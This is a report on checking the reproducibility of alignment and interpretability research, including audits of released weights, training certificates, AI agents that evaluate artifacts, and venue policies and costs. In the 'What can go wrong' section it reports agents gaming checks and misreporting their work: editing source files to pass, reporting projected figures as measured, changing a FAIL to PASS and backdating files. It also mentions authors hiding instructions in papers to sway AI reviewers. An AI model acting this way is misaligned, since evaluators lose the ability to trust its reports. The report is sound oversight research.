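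An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took between two and eight minutes on a GPU. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. In one setting, the substitute was an earlier version of the same model from the developer's own platform. The audit never detected it when it wrote 10% of the answers, and did so only 7% of the time when it wrote 25%. An evaluator would worry about exactly this kind of undetected version change. The method also can't test models whose weights are secret, which rules out most leading commercial models.

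### Verifying the training run

The hardest mismatch to catch is between the released weights and the training that the paper describes. Language models briefly memorize recent training data especially well, which leaves traces of the training order. Statistical methods can use these traces to support a claim that a model was trained on certain data, but they are poor at detecting extra data that the paper doesn't mention. Cryptographic proofs of every update would be stronger, but Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, consider them usually too slow to be practical.

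Liu and Sharma propose a certificate that the training software builds as it runs. For each update, the software records fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state before and after, and a hash of the training data used. Every entry depends on the one before, so changing or removing an entry later would break the chain. The software also repeats a random sample of the updates to check that they produce the recorded weights. Anyone can then check the certificate without retraining the model.

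Liu and Sharma repeated 1% of updates in their tests. If the software picks each update independently, it catches at least one of *k* false updates with probability

1 − 0.99*ᵏ*

That gives a 63% chance of detection for 100 false updates and 95% for 300, but only 1% for one. The method is therefore much better at detecting a substituted dataset than at detecting one small intervention. In the team's experiments, it detected nearly all attacks that added, removed or swapped enough data to matter by the standards of earlier data poisoning research. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by up to 11%.

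An evaluator with such a certificate could have determined which version of the Pile the suspect Pythia model was trained on. The certificate also identifies the final weights, so it would reveal a checkpoint from a different run. But the practical version relies on a disguised program on the authors' computer, which Liu and Sharma assume the authors can't tamper with. K-Veritas similarly relies on an unmodified copy of its software. The certificate covers only training so far, so evaluators would still have to rerun the tests. Since the software must build the certificate during training, evaluators can't get one for checkpoints that researchers have already released.

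## Can AI agents do the checking?

Much of an evaluator's work is installing software, running scripts and comparing the output with a table. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, already do a good deal of this. Researchers have tested them on papers in interpretability, machine learning, software engineering and security.

### MechEvalAgent

At ICML 2026, Bai and colleagues presented MechEvalAgent, a system they built to evaluate research in mechanistic interpretability. This field explains a model's behaviour by finding the internal components that produce it. The team chose it because its claims concern specific mechanisms, which an evaluator can test by rerunning an experiment or trying the same analysis on another model.

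The system needs a plan that states the goal and method, a report of the findings, the code and data, and a walkthrough of the code. Published papers rarely come with a plan, so Bai and colleagues extracted the goals, claims and methods from the papers' text. Several agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Code, then mark up to 23 items as pass or fail. Nine items cover coherence, for example whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the authors report error bars. Eleven cover reproducibility, and three cover whether the findings or method carry over to a new model, new data or a similar task.

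To test reproducibility, a "replicator" agent repeats the experiments in a fresh session, using the plan, code and walkthrough. In ACM's terms, this is a reproduction. The replicator can't see the report, because it might copy the conclusions or work backwards from them. A separate agent then compares the new results with the report, accepting numbers within 5% of the originals. It also checks whether the replicator relied on outside sources or on information the model memorized in training.

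MechEvalAgent repeats the whole evaluation three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time. This makes failure common. Ten of the reproducibility items apply to every project. If an agent wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, and its errors were independent, a flawless project would still fail at least one of the ten with a probability of

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 projects. Ten were repositories that human researchers had written for published papers. An AI agent produced the other 20, of which half tried to re-establish known findings and half investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Three of the study's authors judged the same projects with the same checklist. The table also shows two restricted versions of the system, one that could read the code but not run it and one that saw only the report.

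| Measure | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with at least one failure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| Agreement with human judges, full system | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Agreement, code but no execution | not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Agreement, report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

The 93.3% figure overstates the problem because it includes projects marked down for repeating a block of code or for an error that the next block fixed. In 11 of the 30 projects, the new numbers differed from the originals by more than 5%, but the conclusions failed to match in only one.

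Agents that couldn't run the code marked far too many items as failed. This was almost inevitable for generalisability, because those items require a successful test on at least one new example. The drop in reproducibility from 80.6% to 57.2% is better evidence that running the code matters.

### How good is the evidence?

Bai and colleagues report that the agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that people found and raised 51 more. Their charts instead show 69 of 86 caught and 68 more raised. The 51 may be the difference between the 137 failures the agent marked in total and the 86 the judges marked. By either count, the agent caught about four in five of the failures that people found.

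The agreement percentages are less informative because the judges marked only 42 reproducibility failures in roughly 300 decisions. A program that passed every item would have caught none of those failures but still agreed with the judges about 86% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the agent.

The agent marked 137 failures, half of which the judges had not marked. It matters more whether these extra failures were real. As many as 19 of them may concern repeated code, which the judges mostly didn't count as a fault. Others were worth finding. In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the replicator got 0.72 in all three evaluations. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. In another project, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing a random one. That project's judge had noted only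 that the justification was insufficient.

People also caught errors that the agent missed. One report presented a number as a neuron's average effect across several tasks, but the judges noticed that it came from a single translation task.

The human-written repositories are the closest to what a conference would receive. They passed 78.9% of items, slightly more than the agent-written projects, and the system agreed with the judges on 80.5%. All but two of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, so at least eight of these ten repositories did. One repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments reported in its paper, on probes and on resistance to attack. Another contained a notebook that wouldn't open because of missing brackets.

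The ten also include the code for ROME. Its update formula is faulty, so it should fail the item on whether the code correctly implements the described computation, but Bai and colleagues don't say whether the agent noticed the mistake. That would have been a useful test, since people took about two years to find it.

The judges were evaluating their own system, and they rated the agent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5, which outsiders might not have done. Only one judge looked at each project, so nobody knows how often two judges would have agreed. The study shows that an agent can find real faults in interpretability code, but it doesn't establish a reliable false-alarm rate.

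The agent was also faster than the judges, who averaged 2.2 hours per project. It usually took less than 30 minutes for agent-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones.

### Agents that recommend badges

*Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* describes ArtifactCopilot, an agent that recommends Available, Functional and Reusable badges. The paper bases its rules partly on interviews with 20 people who had evaluated, prepared or reproduced artifacts. Only output that the agent produces by running the artifact counts as evidence. If the agent has to change the algorithm, the model, the metric or the main data processing, the artifact can't earn a Functional badge.

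ArtifactCopilot's recommendation exactly matched the human decision 70.6% of the time on 60 artifacts from recent software engineering conferences. When it recommended at least a Functional badge, it was right 98.6% of the time, but it missed about 10 of the 34 artifacts that deserved one. It gave the same recommendation in all three runs for only 32 of the 60 artifacts.

People aren't very consistent either. When two of the researchers tried an early version of the rules on 24 artifacts, they agreed on the final badges for only 54% of them. They agreed much more often after clarifying the rules. Clear rules also helped other agents. OpenAI's Codex matched 39.4% of the human decisions when it had only ACM's badge policy, and 67.8% when it had the detailed rules and instructions for each stage. Agents, like new committee members, are apparently confused by unwritten criteria.

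In *Artisan*, Baek and Pradel (2026) had an agent write scripts that regenerate published results from their artifacts. The agent produced working scripts for 44 of 60 results, at an average of $0.45 and 48 minutes each, and found 20 new errors in papers or artifacts. This design suits a committee because an evaluator can read and rerun the script without trusting the agent's verdict.

An agent can also be useful when it fails. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, built a toolkit that tries to install security artifacts. It succeeded with 28% of those that people had managed to run. For the rest, it leaves a log of every command and error, which gives a person somewhere to start. The toolkit also rates how reproducible an artifact looks from its paper and README. With its stages combined, it correctly classified just over 72% of papers as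 reproducible or not. A committee should be wary of rejecting artifacts on the text-based rating alone, because authors could learn to write READMEs that score well.

These three teams worked with artifacts from already published papers. In a live evaluation, an agent would also have to deal with authors who answer questions and send fixes.

### ReproBridge

Wang and colleagues designed ReproBridge to repair an artifact so that the next person or agent can run it. Before running anything, its agents write down the data, settings and calculation behind each result. They then build a working environment, run the experiments and record every repair. Finally, they package the corrected code with installation scripts, a launcher for each experiment and a guide that explains their choices. A separate agent reviews the plan, the results and the finished package. If the paper and code disagree, ReproBridge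 follows the paper and flags the conflict for the authors.

To test the packages, Wang and colleagues gave four models the 1,029 measurements that people had already matched. In each of three rounds, every model worked on each paper in two separate sessions, one with the authors' original release and one with the ReproBridge package. An attempt succeeded if its number fell within the range expected from five human runs and an auditing agent found no cheating. The table shows averages over the three rounds. Costs are the average total per round divided by 36 papers, excluding GPU time.

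| Model | Success with original release | Success with ReproBridge package | API cost per paper, original | API cost per paper, package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | $11 | $9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | $88 | $70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | $48 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | $97 | $80 |

Average success rose from 76.4% to 92.6%, with the largest gains for the weaker models. Some of the benefit comes from keeping earlier work. In a smaller test on 12 papers, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 73.9% of measurements when given the original release, 93.0% when given the full package, and 81.2% when given only another agent's leftover code, scripts and logs.

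The packages sometimes did harm. In one round of tests across the four models, 813 failures became successes, but 136 successes became failures.

Wang and colleagues also tried an older benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to run published code and answer questions about the output. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, completed 62.2% of the benchmark's 45 projects when given the original code and 73.3% when given ReproBridge packages.

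Opus 5's 89.2% is impressive, because a committee would normally start from the original release. But people had been able to match every measurement in this test. An artifact evaluation committee needs to know both how often an agent confirms sound results and how often it wrongly confirms unsound ones, and this test mainly measures the first.

### What can go wrong

**False alarms.** An agent that lists dozens of trivial faults wastes the time it was supposed to save. ReproBridge's auditor avoids most false alarms by requiring specific evidence for each accusation and having a second agent try to refute it. Two people checked 818 outcomes from eight papers and found that the auditor had wrongly flagged 4 of the 779 valid ones. But that auditor looks for cheating, which is easier to define than a badly justified conclusion. False alarms do less damage in artifact evaluation than in paper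 review, because authors can reply before anyone decides.

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes, but it still occasionally altered the code it had copied for testing. An agent that quietly fixes a bug can hide the kind of mismatch that an evaluation should reveal. A committee should therefore run the untouched release first and require a list of every later change.

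Agents sometimes report a number that they didn't properly measure. When agents worked from the original releases, ReproBridge's main auditor rejected 330 of the 3,473 results that matched the published figures, or 9.5%. It rejected about a fifth of Gemini's matching results. When agents worked from the packages, the overall rejection rate fell to 1.0%, probably because the experiments were easier to run and agents had less reason to take shortcuts.

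In one case, an agent measured a training time of about 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, which it had projected from part of the data. It edited the files after the program had finished. In another case, the scores were genuine, but the agent changed a "FAIL" to "PASS" in the audit record and backdated some files.

The main auditor, an OpenAI model, missed 8 of 39 invalid results in the human check, and a second auditor, based on Opus 5, missed 15. The Opus 5 auditor also rejected none of the 961 matching results that Opus 5 itself had obtained from the original releases, while the main auditor rejected 43. This doesn't prove favouritism, because the Opus 5 auditor was more lenient with every model, but it is a good reason to choose an auditor from a different developer.

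Bai and colleagues mention that some authors have hidden instructions in papers to raise their scores from AI reviewers. A repository has many more places to hide such instructions, including READMEs, code comments and program output. Withholding the report from the replicating agent helps only a little, since the agent still has to read the code. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from other systems, limits the damage that hostile code can do but doesn't stop hidden instructions from influencing the agent's judgement. None of the tests of MechEvalAgent, ArtifactCopilot or ReproBridge included authors who were trying to fool the agent. A conference could test for this by planting false instructions and known bugs in a few sample artifacts.

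Reviewers may trust an AI agent's report too much. Eight researchers evaluated artifacts with and without ArtifactCopilot's reports. They felt more confident with a report and agreed with it in 15 of 16 reviews. The study was too small to tell whether the reports were nearly always right or the reviewers deferred to them. *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* warns that AI makes it easy for authors to produce a polished artifact with little evidence behind it.

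**Cost.** ArtifactCopilot costs about $0.13 per run with a cheap model, but reproducing the main tables of a machine learning paper costs much more. At the prices in the table, one attempt at each of the 35 artifacts in the earlier illustrative budget would cost about $380 with Gemini or $3,400 with Opus 5, and three attempts would triple that. GPU time could easily cost more than the model, because each session in the ReproBridge test could use eight GPUs for up to 24 hours, or 192 GPU-hours per paper.

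Building a ReproBridge package costs another $140 per paper in API charges. With the Claude models, the savings would repay this only after 8 to 13 further reproductions, and few artifacts attract that many. The package makes more sense as a check that authors run before submission, which is the main use Wang and colleagues have in mind. Finding a missing file or a wrong learning rate could be worth $140 to those authors even if nobody else ran the code.

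### What to delegate

A committee could already use agents to check that every promised file is present, record hashes, install the software and run the authors' scripts. They could also re-evaluate a released checkpoint and recompute scores from saved answers. These tasks leave logs and output files that a person can inspect. The agent should work on a copy of the artifact, and an agent from a different developer should audit the results. An evaluator should then trace at least the most important numbers back to the original output, since even the better auditor missed a fifth of the invalid results.

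Part of the work of comparing code with a paper is worth delegating to agents. They can search thousands of lines for possible contradictions, but many of their findings may be trivial or wrong, so a person has to confirm each one and judge whether it affects the result. Agents can also manage a retraining run once someone has decided that the result justifies the computing.

People should still decide which claims the evaluation must cover, whether a repair changes the experiment, and whether to award the badge. They should also judge whether the evidence supports the authors' explanation. An agent could run the length test on the deception probe described earlier, but someone first has to suspect that length matters. Agents may also suggest alternative explanations, as MechEvalAgent did when it pointed out the random circuit, and evaluators should ask them to.

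## How could an alignment or interpretability venue adopt it?

No single venue could introduce artifact evaluation for all alignment research, because researchers publish it at machine learning conferences and their workshops, in journals from several disciplines, on AI companies' websites, and on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

A conference or journal can make evaluation a condition of acceptance. A workshop has less leverage, but it may be a good place to start because authors often revise workshop papers and publish them again at a conference. If a workshop evaluator found the wrong checkpoint in the release, the authors could replace it before the final version came out.

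Companies can publish alignment research on their own sites, where no outside editor can insist on seeing the code or weights. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), for example, appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. It describes AI agents that devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

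### The Alignment Journal

The obvious candidate to adopt artifact evaluation is the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal with philanthropic funding. It began by inviting selected authors, and announced on 22 October 2026 that it was open for submissions (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*).

The Journal "strongly encourages" authors to make empirical and computational work reproducible. It recommends that they describe their methods in enough detail, ideally in a separate section, and upload code, data and similar material to robust repositories. Reviewers and editors should consider how easy the work is to reproduce when deciding whether to accept it. If authors haven't shared something that others need, the reviewer who writes the "reviewer abstract" should warn readers there. This abstract is a short public guide to the paper's strengths, weaknesses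 and likely audience, and the Journal now seems to call it a review summary.

The October announcement doesn't appear to have changed this policy, and the Journal has apparently not appointed a committee to run authors' code.

The policy is firmer than those of the big machine learning conferences, where reviewers may ignore the code. Readers also learn more from a public warning than from a missing badge. But authors who upload the wrong checkpoint would get no warning, because the promised file is there.

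The Journal's scope limits how much an evaluation there could achieve. Each paper should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a protocol with an analysed guarantee. Editors will normally reject several kinds of paper without review:

- benchmark and dataset papers
- tests of what models can do, or tend to do, that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance
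- interpretability findings with no formal claim about what such findings can establish

These rules exclude many of the papers in which a checkpoint could differ from the text. The Alignment Journal does want rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems, and it accepts experiments that test a theoretical claim. But of the four papers its homepage recently listed as under review, only one mentioned experiments in its abstract. At that rate, a few evaluators on call would be enough, without a standing committee. Machine-checked proofs might be the most common artifact, in which case OOPSLA's checks for proofs would transfer directly.

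A journal has a big advantage over a conference because it has no printing deadline. An evaluator who waits two weeks for a GPU delays only one paper. Other journals already check artifacts late in the process. The *research transparency* guidelines of APSR, a political science journal, require authors to submit a reproducibility package once their paper is conditionally accepted, and the journal then reviews it. The Alignment Journal could do the same for its empirical papers and have the evaluator add a paragraph to the review summary saying which results they obtained and how. This would avoid two papers carrying the same badge after very different checks.

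The Alignment Journal would first need to change its withdrawal rule. Under the plans it published before its launch, authors who can't agree with reviewers on the wording of the reviewer abstract may withdraw the paper. If the abstract also reported a failed evaluation, authors could hide the result by withdrawing. The Journal publicly lists papers under review, so an attentive reader might notice that one had disappeared, but wouldn't know why.

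The Alignment Journal is also developing AI tools, which it describes in a post on adapting to AI. Before a paper goes to reviewers, one tool will look for mistakes that an editor can easily confirm. If it proves accurate, the Journal may return flagged papers to their authors, who could resubmit after fixing the problems or explaining that there weren't any. Another tool suggests reviewers. The Journal may also buy specialised AI reports on papers, at about $30 each, and show them to reviewers only after the reviewers have submitted their own reports.

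These tools mostly work on the manuscript. The first could also check that an artifact's files are complete. The Journal expects few submissions at first, so its editors can audit the tools' output by hand, which would be impossible at NeurIPS.

### Models that evaluators can't reach

Many alignment papers test commercial models, which a company can change or retire before anyone repeats the experiment. The best remedy is for authors to save the prompts, the full answers, the dates, the exact model name, and the grader's version and instructions when they run the experiment. An evaluator can then rescore the answers even if the model is gone, but can't use them to prove which model wrote them. A dated model name also helps, though Ristea and Mavroudis got dozens of different system codes when they tested OpenAI's dated names.

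Researchers can also repeat the experiment on an open model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried this with a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI on reward seeking, which means caring about whatever produces the reward in training instead of the intended task. The original team used synthetic documents to teach checkpoints from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as their users, wanted another. They then measured whether later checkpoints sided more with the grader.

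vigji used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from before and after that kind of training, and the effect did not appear. This is useful evidence about how general the finding is. It can't show that the original numbers were wrong, because the models were different, and checking those numbers would take access to OpenAI's checkpoints. vigji released the code, the training documents, the adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) and every evaluation output, so others can at least examine the negative result closely.

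A venue could ask authors who study a closed model to run the main experiment on one open model as well, so that evaluators have something to rerun. Requiring this would be unfair where the behaviour appears only in the strongest models.

### Large experiments

Some alignment experiments need less compute than their subject suggests. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent trained its model for about 30 minutes at a time on a single H200 GPU. An evaluator could repeat the winning method in an afternoon to check the claim that it reduces deception. To check the claim that agents are good at finding such methods, the evaluator would have to repeat the whole search, which is a much larger job.

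For bigger runs, authors can supply a scaled-down version and justify it, as NDSS asks, but this gives weaker evidence about behaviour seen only in large models.

Evaluators might also borrow hardware. The Center for AI Safety offers safety researchers free use of 80 A100 GPUs, according to its *Compute Cluster* page. Under the idealised budget given earlier for 35 artifacts, re-evaluating every checkpoint three times would take about 41 GPU-hours. That is half an hour on the whole cluster, or about five hours with a tenfold allowance for inefficiency. Repeating all the fine-tuning runs three times would take 15 hours. The cluster exists for research projects, so a venue would have to negotiate access for evaluation, but it would need very little of the cluster's time.

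A shared service that hosts large open models would save each evaluator from having to set up the model. The service would have to load the authors' exact file, confirmed by its hash, and report the numerical precision. Otherwise, the evaluator couldn't tell a wrong checkpoint from a compressed one. Evaluators should log in to the authors' machines only as a last resort, for the reasons D'Elia and colleagues give.

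### Artifacts that are unsafe to publish

Alignment researchers sometimes train models to deceive or to comply with harmful requests, and they collect prompts that defeat the safeguards of deployed products. Security conferences have dealt with similar material for years. USENIX recommends that authors put sensitive artifacts in an archive such as Zenodo with restricted access, which stores the file permanently but lets its owner decide who may open it. Everything else must be public, and authors who restrict access to harmless files risk losing their paper's acceptance.

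The USENIX committee will also evaluate artifacts that authors can't release, including exploits under embargo. Evaluators must keep them confidential and delete them afterwards. The *Economic Journal* has a similar practice. Its guide for authors, *Before you submit your paper for the first time*, says that the data editor and a team of replicators may get temporary access to data that the journal has exempted from its sharing rules, solely to check reproducibility.

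An alignment venue could copy this arrangement almost unchanged. Researchers submitting a paper on a deceptive model might publish the training code, a harmless sample of the data and the model's scored answers, and require an access request for the weights. They should also publish the hash of the restricted file, so that anyone who gets access later can confirm that the committee tested the same file.

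Deciding which artifacts are too dangerous to release is harder than storing them. Authors whose code is messy have a reason to exaggerate the danger. USENIX has the paper's reviewers judge each justification for withholding artifacts, which works only if some reviewers know enough about misuse to challenge it.

### Work outside any venue

Forum posts don't go through an acceptance decision, so someone else has to choose the work, pay for the evaluation and publish the result. The Unjournal does this for research in economics, quantitative social science and policy. The public can rate or suggest papers in its list, *Research candidates for evaluation*, and the team chooses some of them for independent evaluation. The Unjournal covers AI governance, but its evaluators would need different skills to rerun an interpretability experiment.

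The same approach could suit alignment research published on company websites. An outside group could pick the papers that others rely on most and publish its findings whether or not the company cooperated. A company that cooperated could have its release checked before posting if it let outsiders see the results first.

The volume of such work may soon be a bigger problem than access to it. The Alignment Journal mentions *Mirror*, a journal of interpretability research carried out and written up entirely by language models. People can't check papers as fast as models produce them, so any evaluation there would have to be mostly automatic.

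### A small field with many conflicts

Alignment researchers often know each other, share funders, and move between the same companies and institutes, so an evaluator may have worked with a paper's authors or hope to work for them. The Alignment Journal had not decided on a conflict-of-interest policy when it set out its plans. It has since added an ombudsman role, in which a member of the advisory board hears complaints against editors. This helps after something has gone wrong, but a venue still needs a rule about who may evaluate which artifacts.

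Artifact evaluators can come from outside the field more easily than paper reviewers can. A competent engineer from a systems or security conference could check whether a checkpoint refuses 92% of the requests, whereas a reviewer has to know the field to judge whether a theory of deception is important. The evaluator can also publish a log of every command so that suspicious readers can repeat the check. Judging whether the evidence supports the paper's explanation does take expertise, so a venue might pair an outsider with someone from the field for that part.

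The Alignment Journal also lets people nominate themselves to review a paper they find interesting, and its editors plan to invite at most one reviewer whom the authors suggest. Self-nomination would help find evaluators who already have the right hardware. It would also attract the authors' friends and rivals, so editors should ask nominees about any such relationship. The Journal acknowledges that payment adds another risk, since editors may favour people they know.

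### Would badges penalise work that can't be released?

Academics who study a commercial model through its API can't release the weights, and company researchers may never get the permission they need. If most papers at a venue carried badges, these researchers' papers would look worse for reasons outside their control. Some might choose less important questions whose artifacts are easier to package. Participants at HotOS had the same fear about students who build hardware.

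Readers have less reason to trust a result that nobody else can test, and a venue shouldn't hide that to be kind. But it can say why an artifact is missing. A label such as "weights belong to another company; saved answers rescored" gives readers far more information than a blank space and distinguishes authors who couldn't share from those who didn't bother.

The Alignment Journal could easily add such reasons to its warnings. It currently tells reviewers that a result loses much of its value if others can't easily reproduce it from what the authors provide, and its policy describes no exemptions. Reviewers who applied this strictly would mark down most studies of frontier systems, work that the Journal says it wants.

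### Replication programmes in AI safety

Organised attempts to replicate AI safety research are only beginning. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a forum post by someone seeking funds for a replication team, states that nobody had systematically reviewed and verified empirical papers in the field. The team would implement each paper from scratch as written, then look for weaknesses such as a poor baseline, an effect found in only one family of models, or a limitation clear in the code but missing from the text. Such replication goes well beyond what an artifact evaluation committee does.

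The team planned to choose papers by their influence on debate and policy, how much other research depends on them, how likely they seem to fail replication, how much the work would cost, and how recent they are. These criteria are sensible for a small budget, but a team that favours doubtful papers will find more failures than is typical, so its results couldn't be used to estimate the field's error rate. According to the post, most replications will probably find that everything works, with at most two very minor problems.

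The author rejected offering bounties to volunteers because even a minimal replication could require thousands of dollars of computing. The plan was to hire people, starting with a summer pilot. If a replication failed, the team would consult the paper's authors, publish what it had tried, and include the authors' comment if they still disagreed.

Several readers doubted that a team was needed. One asked for a case from the last five years in which an early replication would have saved other researchers a lot of effort. The author offered an older case, a Redwood Research paper on adversarial training whose authors later admitted that parts of the original write-up were misleading. Another reader suggested that AI companies already test any technique they mean to use. The author thought this unlikely and added that the companies don't publish the results anyway. A third argued that important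 findings attract scrutiny anyway. The author replied that much other research may rest on them by then.

It is fair to ask for an example, and a single self-corrected paper doesn't fully provide one. ROME's coding error, which misled researchers for about two years, is a better example, although it comes from model editing.

Individuals already do some of this work. vigji's replication took place during ARENA, a training course for people who want to work on alignment. Such courses could supply many more replications, as university classes did for the ML Reproducibility Challenge, though with the same bias towards quick experiments.

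### Four designs

Consider the conference from the earlier budget, with 60 accepted papers. Its organisers could choose between four designs, or combine them:

- **Optional badges after acceptance.** Authors of 35 papers apply, and three evaluators spend 13 hours each on every artifact, the average in the SC survey.
- **Compulsory availability with stated exemptions.** One person spends two hours on each of the 60 papers, comparing the archive with what the authors promised, recording hashes and reading any request for an exemption.
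- **Re-evaluation of every released checkpoint.** One evaluator spends five hours on each paper that comes with weights. At the large machine learning conferences about 18% of papers do, which would be 11 here, but suppose that the venue's rules raise this to 20.
- **Full checks on a random sample.** The organisers draw six papers, and two evaluators spend 40 hours each on every one. They compare the code with the paper, rerun the tests, retrain at a smaller scale if they can, and test at least one rival explanation.

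Apart from the 13 hours, these figures are guesses. We can convert them to money using what alignment venues pay reviewers. ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference whose proceedings served as a trial for the Alignment Journal, offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 to the reviewer who wrote the abstract. The journal estimates that this came to about $850 per paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 plus the abstract. It considered an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable for its own papers.

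Neither figure comes with a number of hours, so the payments in the table are rough estimates. If a careful review takes ten hours, ODYSSEY paid about $30 an hour, and the Journal, with 2.5 reviews per paper, would pay about $120. If a review takes five hours, both rates double. The estimates also leave out computing and the chairs' time.

| Design | Evaluators' hours | Estimated payment | Likely to detect | Likely to miss |
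|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional badges | 1,365 | $41,000 to $164,000 | Broken code and wrong scores in artifacts that authors submit | Anything in the 25 papers whose authors don't apply |
| Compulsory availability | 120 | $3,600 to $14,400 | Missing files; weights that someone replaces later | Files that are present but wrong |
| Re-evaluation of checkpoints | 100 | $3,000 to $12,000 | Wrong weights that change the score; tests that differ from the paper's | Undisclosed training data; errors in the training code |
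| Random full checks | 480 | $14,400 to $57,600 | Most kinds of mismatch, and some faulty explanations | Nearly everything in the 54 papers not drawn |

The last three designs together would take 700 hours, about half as many as optional badges. Most of the difference comes from optional badges having three people repeat the same work on each artifact. With two evaluators per artifact, optional badges would take 910 hours.

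Computing hardly affects the comparison, except for full checks. Re-evaluating 20 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each would take under 80 GPU-hours, even at ten times the idealised estimate. But if a full check needs thousands of dollars of computing, as the replication team expects, the GPUs could cost more than the evaluators would at ODYSSEY's rate.

### What a random sample would tell a venue

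A sample of six papers is a poor way to catch particular errors. Suppose *m* of the 60 papers have a serious mismatch and a full check always finds it. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − C(60 − *m*, 6) / C(60, 6)

where C(*n*, 6) is the number of ways to choose six papers from *n*. If *m* is 6, the chance is 48%, and on average the evaluators would find only 0.6 of the six bad papers.

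The sample is more useful for estimating how common mismatches are in alignment research, which optional badges can't show because authors select themselves. If the evaluators check *n* random papers and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For six papers that is 39%, which is almost useless. It falls to 9.5% for 30 papers, which would take five years at this pace. Several workshops and conferences could reach 30 in one year if they used the same checks and pooled their results.

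Authors mustn't be able to opt out after the draw, or the estimate would suffer from the same self-selection as badges. If some papers in the sample can't be checked because their models are closed, the venue should count them separately and publish how many there are. The organisers should announce before authors submit that there will be a draw. A one-in-ten chance of a full check might persuade some authors to look over their own code first, although no venue has tested this.

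### Paying evaluators

Volunteers evaluate artifacts for systems conferences, so the amounts in the table are what an alignment venue would spend if it paid for the work. The Journal already intends to pay its reviewers hundreds of dollars to read the text, so it could hardly ask people to run the code for free.

The Journal's proposed pay schedule wouldn't suit artifact evaluation. It pays $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices, and doubles this for an excellent review. It adds $100 for each week the review is early and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, one week early, earns $600. A reviewer who spent another ten hours running the experiments would earn nothing extra unless the editor rated the review excellent, and would probably lose the bonus for finishing early. A separate fee for evaluation would fix this. If a paper review takes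 ten hours, paying two evaluators for 13 hours each would roughly double what the Journal spends on reviewing an empirical paper.

Some of the people best placed to do the work can't be paid for it. The Alignment Journal notes that many government employees, including those at the UK's AI Security Institute, and foreign graduate students on education visas can't accept such payments. It plans to let them direct the fee to a charity, which it admits is a much weaker incentive. The restriction would matter more for artifact evaluation than for paper review, because doctoral students do most of the artifact evaluation.
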